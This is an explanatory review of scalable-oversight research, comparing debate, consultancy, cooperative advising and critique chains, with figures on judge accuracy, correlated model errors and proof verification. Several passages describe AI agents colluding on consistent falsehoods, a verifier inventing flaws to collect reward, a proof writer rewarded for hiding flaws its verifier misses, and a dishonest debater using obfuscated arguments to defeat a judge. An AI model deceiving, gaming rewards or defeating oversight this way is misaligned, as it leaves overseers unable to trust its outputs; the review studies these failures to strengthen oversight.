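*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the clearest recent gain for human judges. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about topics such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. For example, they had to decide whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or funded exploratory research and then gave up. They then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Another group questioned a single consultant instead.

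| Group | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

The rise in accuracy after debate is significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), while consultancy had no significant effect. The debate group started below 50%, but a drift back from initial bad luck wouldn't favour the truth so clearly. Of the people who started out wrong, 35% switched, compared with 11% of those who started out right. After consultancy, the two shares were 41% and 44%, as one would expect if people followed the consultant regardless of which side it was on. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, which is worrying because their accuracy didn't improve.

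The benefit is smaller than the headline suggests, though. With 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't significantly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8%. The two groups' changes in accuracy differ by 18.8 points, and a rough calculation from the counts in the table gives p ≈ 0.03, before any correction for the number of comparisons. This is decent evidence that debate moves people in the right direction, but weak evidence that their final judgments are reliable.

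Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues reached 88% accuracy, perhaps because their debaters could back up a claim with a verified quote from the story. In the newer study, a confident paragraph about Concorde and a confident denial could look equally well informed to a layperson. Grouping individual verdicts into panels of three and taking the majority helped somewhat, bringing accuracy after debate to 62.5%. Letting human judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

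The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which narrowly missed significance, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Gemma, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-4o and two Gemini models didn't change significantly. The experimenters suggest that the models probably knew many of these facts from training and so learned little from the debates. A judge that is already right 85% of the time also has far fewer errors for a debate to correct than correct answers it could overturn.

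Both this study and the one by Elasky and colleagues suggest that, to benefit from the exchange, a judge needs to learn something from it that she couldn't have worked out as well alone. The human judges learned facts, and the models judging code learned of a specific test to run. The studies disagree about whether weak AI judges can benefit, which the difference in their tasks may partly explain. A judge can check a broken program by working through it, but she can't check a claim about the history of aviation that way.

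### Cooperative advisers and weak judges

If a judge is too weak to decide between opponents, the advisers can instead settle the disagreement themselves. In the cooperative protocol of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, judges were 62.1% accurate on average, compared with 49.2% in debate. Accuracy was higher with cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations, and in 8 of them the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

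The experimenters kept only questions on which exactly one of the two advisers started with the right answer. A judge who picked an adviser at random would therefore have scored 50%, so on average debate did not help these judges choose. A judge who knew which adviser in each pair was stronger and always sided with it would have scored 64.6% on average, higher than under either protocol.

The benefit of cooperation depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group of judges but trailed debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. This result needs repeating because it comes from only one pair of advisers. In the other experiments, the judges differed too little in ability to make this comparison.

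The likely reason is simple. The judge's accuracy under cooperation is roughly

P(advisers agree on the truth) + P(advisers still disagree) × q,

where q is her chance of choosing correctly between two opposing advisers. In debate, the advisers always disagree, so her accuracy is roughly q. For a very weak judge, q is close to one half. If the advisers agree on the truth 60% of the time, still disagree 4% of the time and agree on an error in the rest, she scores 62% without any skill at all. A judge with q = 0.75 would score 63%, and debate would serve her better.

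In the experiment, the advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both advisers settled on a wrong answer, the judge almost never caught it. Cooperation thus moved the decision from a weak model to two stronger ones, which is sensible if they are honest but dangerous otherwise. The paper assumes that the advisers generally follow their instructions, and warns that a fundamentally dishonest adviser would make either protocol vulnerable.

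### How to compare a critique chain with a debate

None of these experiments compares a critique chain that includes a C2 with an alternating-turn debate on the same questions. The closest is Elasky and colleagues' comparison of a single critique with simultaneous debate. A direct test could start with answers whose correctness is known and add to each a critique and a reply to that critique. At this length, a debate differs from a chain only in that the critic has to attack the answer and the writer of the reply is trying to win. Varying these two features separately gives four conditions.

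| | Neutral writer evaluates the critique | Author of the answer writes a reply to win |
|---|---|---|
| Critic may agree or object | Critique chain | Free critic with a committed defender |
| Critic must object | Committed critic with a neutral C2 | Alternating-turn debate |

Within each row, both conditions should use the same answer and critique, so that only the reply changes. The experiment also needs a version with one critique and no reply, and one with two independent critiques, which takes about as much work as a critique and a reply. In another version, the defender should write without seeing the critique. If the judge does just as well with that defence, answering the specific objection isn't what helps her.

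The judges should be people or models that often answer the questions incorrectly without help, and the experimenters should tell them what instructions each writer received. No person should see the same question twice. Some questions should depend on evidence hidden from the judges, and others should come with all the evidence, because debate has performed very differently in these two settings.

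The experiment also needs enough bad critiques. The experimenters could choose material in which right answers often face mistaken objections and wrong answers face sound ones. They should report how long each judge took, and give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers to show whether a reply only made the judge more lenient.

The study would have to be large. Suppose the choice between a neutral C2 and a defender's rebuttal changes 6% of verdicts, and two thirds of those changes are improvements. Accuracy then rises by 2 percentage points. Detecting that gain with 80% probability would take roughly 1,200 questions per comparison, even if the same AI judge evaluates both versions of each question in separate runs. ARC-AGI-2's 120 problems are far too few, and the 976 code problems are slightly too few.

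## What happens to errors that nobody rebuts?

An unrebutted error is a false statement, in an answer or a critique, that no later speaker contests. Both critique chains and debates leave some errors unrebutted. The critic may miss a flaw, the next speaker may accept a false criticism, or the last speaker may be wrong with nobody left to reply.

### How an error survives

Suppose the critic doesn't notice that the averaging function crashes on an empty list and complains only that `numbers` is a vague name. In a critique chain, the C2 writer has to evaluate that complaint and can do so without testing the function. In a debate, Bob loses if the judge accepts the function, so he has a reason to keep looking and may find the crash before his next turn. But under Irving and colleagues' strict rule, an agent that switches arguments loses, so Bob would lose for raising the crash even though he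 is right about it.

The critic can also miss a flaw while appearing to check carefully. In a pilot debate run by Elasky and colleagues, a model gave 300 as its answer to a competition problem about sharing candy among 25 students. The official answer is different, but the same model, acting as critic, approved the derivation and the arithmetic. It did not question how the proposer had interpreted the problem.

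Suppose the critic claims that the function rounds down, so that the average of 1 and 2 is 1. This was true in Python 2, where dividing one whole number by another dropped the fraction, but in Python 3 the function returns 1.5. If the C2 writer also assumes the old rule, the judge reads two texts that both report a nonexistent flaw, and the author of the function can't object. In a debate, Alice can reply, and running the function once proves her right.

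A rebuttal doesn't always end a dispute, though. In another debate from the same study, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot a step that updates a counter, and concluded that the program fails. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the trace. On a grid puzzle, a critic misread a 6 as a 7 and still insisted on the 7 after the proposer quoted the row. The judge could settle either dispute only by checking the program or the grid herself.

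Both protocols end with a statement that nobody can rebut. If a chain ends with a C3 claiming that the product page calls the function on an empty list, nobody can point out that the page first checks whether the list is empty. Nobody can correct an error in Bob's final turn either. Adding another level or turn only creates a new last statement. Irving and colleagues say that by the end of a working debate, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. They suggest testing this by asking for her opinion after different statements.

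Nobody can rebut the judge's ruling either. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, both debaters correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected the program for a bug that one of its lines prevents. In another, the critic's final speech correctly named zero as an input that breaks the program, and the judge wrongly replied that the program has a special case for zero.

### What silence means under different rules

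Suppose the critic reports both the real crash and the imaginary rounding. Alice replies only that callers never pass an empty list. The judge's ruling then depends on how the protocol treats Alice's silence about rounding.

| Rule for an unanswered claim | What the judge does with the rounding claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Treats it as true | The function fails because of a flaw it doesn't have |
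| Undecided | Sets it aside | The verdict depends only on the claim about callers |
| Left to the judge | Runs the function on 1 and 2 | She gets 1.5 and dismisses the claim |

Competitive debating is close to the first rule, since debaters lose credit for failing to answer every opposing argument. This rewards quantity, because a critic who invents twenty flaws needs only one to go unanswered. In the design by Irving and colleagues, a debater only has to show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. Alice could ignore the crash, show that the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, and win. This discourages critics from padding a good objection with bad ones and keeps the debate short, but it can also throw out a true criticism along with a false one. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find the rule unintuitive and keep believing a convincing point that nobody answered.

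The rule also has to work for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, where one weak piece shouldn't defeat the whole argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it.

Debate can also allow for questions it can't settle. An agent can say that it doesn't know, or that the question would take too many turns, and the judge should reward this if the agent successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. Without that condition, agents could plead ignorance about everything.

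The two-step debate that Saunders and colleagues tested implicitly treats silence as concession, because an answer counts as good unless the judge finds its critique helpful. An answer therefore benefits when the critic leaves out a flaw. Elasky and colleagues' judges rule on the answer itself, and Wen and colleagues ask the top critic to answer the original question, so in both designs the judge can act on a flaw that nobody mentioned. These designs are more forgiving of critics' omissions, but the judge has to find the missing flaw herself, which the critics were supposed to do for her.

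### Why a stake makes silence informative

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the judge can accept a claim that the opposing debater doesn't rebut. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. Each may reveal one pixel during the debate. Alice says that a particular pixel is green. If Bob knows this is false, he can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can conclude that Alice is telling the truth.

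The inference from Bob's silence works because he can see the pixel, can expose a lie about it, and loses if he leaves a lie unchallenged. His silence would be much weaker evidence if he had already used his pixel, couldn't see the picture, or had no interest in the outcome.

Critics in a one-sided chain have no such interest. Under Wen and colleagues' guidelines, critics should prioritise errors that affect the final judgment, and reporting minor ones is optional. A critic who noticed the crash but thought it harmless could leave it out within these guidelines. Another might have missed it or stopped looking. The judge reads the same text in all these cases, so she can't tell whether the critic examined the empty list and found no problem.

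Bob's silence is more informative because he would have mentioned a flaw if he had found one he could prove. How informative it is still depends on how well he can find flaws, and an incentive to look doesn't help him if he and Alice share a false belief.

### What happens when both texts below are wrong

For the hard questions described earlier, Wen and colleagues broke down their AI critics' accuracy by whether the two texts being compared were right or wrong.

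| Model and level | Both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both inputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, critique | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, C2 | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, C3 | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, critique | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, C2 | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, C3 | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

Higher-level critics almost never corrected an error that both inputs shared. When the inputs disagreed, the critics did about as well as chance. Critics that followed the majority and guessed on ties would produce roughly these results. Qwen fits this pattern at every level. Gemma's first critics were more independent, but this hurt them more than it helped. When both responses were right, they abandoned them 35.7% of the time, and when both were wrong, they corrected them 13.6% of the time.

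Qwen's 1.1% is especially bad because the model had answered each of these questions correctly at least once in ten tries, so a fresh attempt would probably have been right more often. Reading two wrong responses seems to have steered the critic away from correct answers it could have found alone.

The three critique levels aren't fully comparable. The paper defines the input types only for the first critique. For C2 and C3, the types presumably refer to the two critiques directly below. The three levels would then cover different sets of questions, so Gemma's fall from 13.6% to 2.7% doesn't show that a C3 does worse than a first critique on the same question.

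Shared errors can limit the whole chain. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. Two independent responses are both right 9% of the time, split 42% of the time and both wrong 49% of the time. With Qwen's rates for the first critique, its accuracy would be

0.09 × 98.4% + 0.42 × 55.5% + 0.49 × 1.1% ≈ 32.7%.

This is close to what happened on the hard questions, where critique raised Qwen's average accuracy from 28.0% to 32.1%. Even a critic that always chose the right response when exactly one of the two was right would reach only about 51%, because it would still fail in nearly all the cases where both were wrong.

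### Why a debate can miss the same errors

Debate has the same problem when both debaters believe the error. Irving and colleagues recommend giving the debaters the same weights, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. They also suggest letting each agent see the other's internal activations, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover. These measures don't expose an honest mistake, because both copies make it. If Alice also believes that Python rounds down, she will argue that rounding doesn't matter instead of denying Bob's false criticism.

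Debaters may also have no reason to raise a flaw they know about. Suppose Bob offers a rival averaging function that adds up the numbers in a loop but, like Alice's, divides by the length of the list. Both functions crash on an empty list. If Bob mentions the crash, he damages his own answer as much as Alice's, so neither brings it up, and the judge picks a winner that still crashes. This can happen even in a zero-sum game, because the verdict only compares the two answers. The proposer-critic format avoids this because Bob has no rival answer.

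When the game isn't zero-sum, both debaters can gain from keeping quiet about an error. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest. They warned, however, that the agents could collude on statements that were consistent but false. In Elasky and colleagues' format, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win. They didn't train their debaters on the verdicts, so the format didn't encourage collusion. Training on those verdicts would reward a critic for approving any wrong answer that the judge was likely to accept.

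Finally, a debater may run out of turns. Bob could spend every turn arguing about the function's callers and never get to say that the function also fails on a list containing text. The judge should infer nothing from the lack of an answer to a claim if the opponent had no turn left to give one.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A critic from another company may miss the same errors as the answering model, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figure was 42%,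 compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to people who have never seen each other's work. But the overlap matters to a judge whatever causes it. Kim and colleagues had one model act as judge by using its answers as the key for marking other models. A wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, and every judge they tested overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

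Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are usually right. On two-option questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

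so if those models agreed 91% of the time, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In a separate analysis of 130 models, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. The researchers caution that these are correlations. They didn't test debate, where an opponent might expose a mistake that a lone judge would accept.

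The same pattern appears in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The judges were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong on the same pair about 60% of the time, compared with 8% for independent judges. They express this as an effective number of judges,

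n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

Some of the correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, because good judges will all appear wrong on the same mislabelled pair. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, the measured correlation would still be above 0.4. There is therefore better evidence that strong judges disagree with the key in the same places than that they share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors, between language models and another kind of automated judge, and couldn't separate the effect of shared training from that of unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

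### Should the critic be a different model?

The best reason to use a different critic is that models are especially lenient with their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each answer. Models were consistently more likely to accept wrong answers they had produced themselves, even after the analysis accounted for some models being more lenient in general and some errors being easier to accept. A fresh conversation with the same model is therefore a poor substitute for a different critic.

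Using models from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors, though. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

Low correlation can make a small model look like a better critic than it is. The leading models were 89% accurate on average and the small ones 66%. Combining these figures with the correlations gives a rough estimate of how often a second judge would disagree with a leading model.

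| Second judge | Disagrees when the first is wrong | Disagrees when the first is right |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 52% | 6% |
| Small open-weight model | 57% | 33% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

The small model would catch only slightly more errors and raise about five times as many false alarms. Independence alone doesn't make a checker useful, since even a coin toss is fully independent. Small models can still help in a majority vote. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the 400 pairs. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, it rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. Part of these gains may come from avoiding ties, which counted as wrong and can't happen with 11 voters. On the 400 pairs, GPT, Claude and Grok alone did better than the larger group, reaching 93.3%.

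Small models may be more useful as critics than as voters. If a small model only votes that a function is wrong, the judge has to weigh that vote against a stronger model's. But if its critique is that the function crashes on an empty list, she can check by running the function, and it no longer matters which model wrote the critique. False alarms then take up her time, but they cause a wrong verdict only if she believes them. Hossain and colleagues tested votes, not written critiques, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

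Training can also make a critic differ from the model it checks, even when both start as copies of the same model. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs and another to predict their outputs. Using the second copy to choose among the first copy's programs worked better than having one model do both jobs. The paper suggests this is because a small model struggles to learn both roles, which is a problem of capacity and not necessarily of shared beliefs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) classifies a base model and its further-trained version as separate families because they often behave so differently.

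A model can also get better at checking itself. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. But this training can't correct an error that is also in the training labels.

The audit described earlier can also compare candidate critics by counting how many of the answering model's wrong answers each one catches and how many right answers it objects to. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating each pairing of automated judge and model against known answers. A general accuracy score can't replace this test because it doesn't show whether the critic fails on the same questions as the model it checks.

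## How far can a judge trust a claim that there is no flaw?

A developer can measure how many errors a critic misses by testing it on answers that experts have already marked. For a new answer, the judge has only the critic's report. If the critic found no errors, she has to decide how likely it is that the answer has none.

### One example can prove a flaw

A critic can prove that an averaging function has a flaw by naming one input that makes it crash, such as an empty list, and one run confirms the crash. The claim that the function never fails covers every possible list. A thousand successful tests support that claim but don't prove it, because they may not have included the empty list.

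In exceptional cases, a judge can confirm that there is no flaw. If a function accepts only the seven days of the week, the judge can try all seven. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. But Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formalising research mathematics can take months or years of expert effort, even with help from AI.

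This asymmetry limits what a C2 can add. The C2 writer can test a critique that names the empty list, but to agree responsibly with "I found no error," the writer has to search the whole answer again, which makes the writer a second first-level critic. The chain is nominally one level deeper, but the judge has about the same evidence as she would from two critics working separately. She may have slightly less if the first critic's clean report made the second one less careful.

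Debate narrows the judge's question to whether Bob named an input that breaks the function. If he didn't, that is evidence that the function works only if he would probably have found such an input had one existed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with AI agents, makes the same point about adversarial checkers: a verifier that "fails to break a claim does not certify it".

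### What is silence worth?

Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and a critic misses 30% of the flawed ones but never objects to a correct answer. Out of 200 answers, the critic raises no objection to the 100 correct ones and 30 of the flawed ones. An answer it doesn't object to therefore has a 30/130, or 23%, chance of being flawed.

If a second and third critic miss flaws independently, only 2.7 of the 100 flawed answers get past all three, and the chance of a flaw falls to 2.7/102.7, or 2.6%. In general, if p is the share of flawed answers, m is the miss rate and n is the number of silent critics, the chance is

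p × mⁿ / (p × mⁿ + 1 − p).

Suppose the critics are copies of one model that can never detect a quarter of flaws. If each copy misses 30 flaws out of 100, those are the 25 it can never detect and 5 of the other 75. Three copies together miss almost none of the 75 detectable flaws, but they still miss all 25 undetectable ones, so if all three report no flaw, the chance that there is one is about 25/125, or 20%.

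| Silent critics | Chance of a flaw if misses are independent | Chance of a flaw if a quarter are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 20.0% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 20.0% |

A developer who measures each critic's miss rate separately can't tell whether the critics miss the same flaws or different ones. To find out, she has to run several critics on the same flawed answers and count the flaws that all of them miss. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) has a separate term for errors in a blind spot common to all critics, because cross-checking leaves those errors in place.

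The share of flawed answers matters too. If 90% of answers are flawed, as they might be on very hard questions, three independent failures to find a flaw still leave a 19.5% chance that one exists. The same result would reassure a judge much less about a research proof than about a routine calculation.

### Do repeated checks miss the same flaws?

Current models miss many flaws in difficult proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge 888 AI-written proofs in university and doctoral-level mathematics, which experts had also marked. The last column below uses its results to calculate the chance that a proof is invalid after one model accepts it, assuming half of all proofs are invalid.

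| Model | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 78.9% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 78.1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 94.0% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 96.4% | 39% |

The team deliberately chose hard cases, keeping proofs on which another model gave inconsistent verdicts, so all four would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

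Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and tested it on 94 proofs it hadn't seen. In a single pass it accepted 23% of the invalid proofs. When the team required eight separate passes to accept a proof, it still accepted 15% of the invalid ones. If the passes had made independent mistakes, that figure would have been less than 0.001%. Acceptance of valid proofs fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, whereas independent mistakes would have cut it to 19%. The passes evidently repeat each other's mistakes on both valid and invalid proofs.

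The sample is small, so the exact figures are uncertain. The real overlap may be larger, because the team had filtered out proofs that were trivial for the verifier's base model. That probably removed some of the flaws this model never detects.

A rule that accepts a proof only if no check reports a flaw makes better use of repeated checks than a majority vote does. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this rule pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Suppose each check has a one-in-three chance of detecting a certain flaw. Nine independent checks would detect it at least once 97% of the time, but a majority of them would detect it only 14% of the time. In the paper's preliminary tests, majority voting barely changed performance, while the pessimistic rule improved it steadily as the number of checks grew. But under this rule, each added check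 is also another chance to reject a valid proof by mistake.

Human experts are also unreliable when they claim that there is no flaw. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that their AI checkers had rejected but human graders had given full marks.

| Checker | Critical flaw the graders missed | Minor flaw | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

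The team was reviewing objections raised by its own method, so an outside check would be useful. If the review is right, some benchmarks penalize a strong critic for finding real errors and reward a critic for missing any flaw that the graders also missed. No test based on expert labels can count the flaws that both experts and models overlook.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its critics

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, which includes meta-verification. In this trained form of C2, a model checks whether the flaws that a verifier reports are real.

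The team began with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The team then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. If the mathematicians' score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier earned

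R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

The format term is 1 if the verifier lays out its analysis as instructed and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier can predict 0, invent a flaw to justify it and collect the full reward. To close the loophole, mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier on their scores. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording or score is wrong. The verifier's new reward multiplies three terms:

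R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Because the terms multiply, a verifier can't make up for reporting an imaginary flaw by predicting the right score. The table shows some cases in which the format is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Mathematicians' score | Verifier's report | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The real flaw, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | An imaginary flaw, score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
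| 0 | No flaw, score 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | A real and an imaginary flaw, score 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | No flaw, score 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the verifier misses a fatal flaw and still gets full marks from the meta-verifier. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must accept any report of no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score term penalises the missed flaw, and it works only because mathematicians have already marked the proof.

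After this training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its score predictions remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier graded these analyses, and its grades were also part of the reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning which analyses the meta-verifier grades highly. Even if the whole gain is real, it means that the verifier invented fewer flaws or described them more accurately, and doesn't show that it found more of the real ones.

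The team next trained a proof writer, which also had to assess its own work. With R_Y for the verifier's score of the proof and R_Z for the quality of the self-assessment, the reward was

R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

R_Z is itself a product. One term measures how closely the writer's own score matches the verifier's, and the other is a meta-verification score. Shao and colleagues intended this to reward a writer for admitting errors, and it does so when the verifier can see them. For a proof with a fatal flaw, the formula gives these rewards:

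| | Verifier finds the flaw | Verifier misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Writer admits the flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Writer claims the proof is correct | 0 | 1 |

A writer therefore has an incentive to be honest only about flaws the verifier can detect. It does better by not reporting any others it finds.

### What does a "correct" label guarantee?

As the proof writer improved, marking its proofs by hand took longer, so the team automated the labels:

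1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes several assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the flaw.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If the process confirms no flaw at all, the proof gets 1, the label for a correct proof.
5. In the remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

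This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figures.

A low score means that several analyses reported a problem and the meta-verifier examined each report, while a score of 1 means only that the process confirmed no problem. A flawed proof can score 1 because every analysis missed the flaw, or because an analysis found it and the meta-verifier wrongly rejected the report.

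Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that are hard to spot. If each analysis independently has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the verifier never finds the flaw, and retraining can then reinforce the error because the flawed proof enters the next training set with a score of 1. If the verifier later finds the fatal flaw and correctly predicts 0, its score term is 1 − |0 − 1| = 0.

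The competition results are fairly reassuring. When searching for proofs of hard problems, the system stopped once a proof had passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians examined its best proofs and accepted full solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The proof of every fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks, and where the system failed, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. But the paper doesn't report how many of the proofs that pass all 64 checks are wrong, which a judge also needs to know. Contest problems also resemble the training data more than open research questions do.

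A designer could tell the C2 to look for missed flaws as well. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) did this when producing training data for verifiers. Its C2 looked for mistakes that the first analysis had missed, steps that it had wrongly flagged, and bad reasoning, and a final step merged the corrections into the analysis. Adding this C2 to a vote of 16 independent analyses raised the trained verifier's score on a test of finding errors from 66.6 to 66.9, but lowered the score of a version that explained its judgments from 65.0 to 63.7. The vote may have left the C2 little to correct, so these results don't rule out larger gains over a single analysis.

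Training can penalise omissions directly if experts list the errors. Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier such a list, so it could lower the score of an analysis that missed an error. The verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, up from 67.3% when training rewarded only the verdict, and it accepted no fewer valid ones. But experts have to find the errors first, which is the work that a critic is meant to save.

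### How an obfuscated argument hides its flaw

Even a motivated opponent who is sure a flaw exists can fail to name it. This happens with the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, in which neither side can locate the faulty step.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding the two primes is far beyond today's computers. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether it has any prime factors apart from itself:

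1. Bob correctly says yes. He reports the result of a standard test and gives a short proof that the test is reliable.
2. Alice says no. She picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that neither of them can tell which side is more likely to contain one.
3. Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he can't say which.
4. Alice supports each claim by splitting it into claims about smaller ranges. Bob has the same problem after every split.
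5. Alice says that Bob's proof must contain a mistake too, although she can't say where.

In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could challenge Alice's false subtotal because he knew the right one. Here he knows only that the overall conclusion is false. If he could reliably pick the half containing the smaller prime, he could factor RSA-2048 by repeating that choice about a thousand times.

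The judge can't help him by checking claims herself. She can test a single candidate with one division, but there are more than 10³⁰⁸ candidates up to the number's square root, and only one is the smaller prime. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that an opponent can do no better than guess at random against such an argument. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can use this to force a draw.

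The trick also works without prime numbers. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, her first assertion is false. If A is true, her second is false, because F is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, and Bob doesn't know which unless he can find out whether A is true. Alice can defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds she has made 1,024 assertions, and only one is false.

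Outside formal logic, Barnes and Christiano recommend a similar method for building such an argument. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right, but would have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer were wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say. She repeats this until she has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

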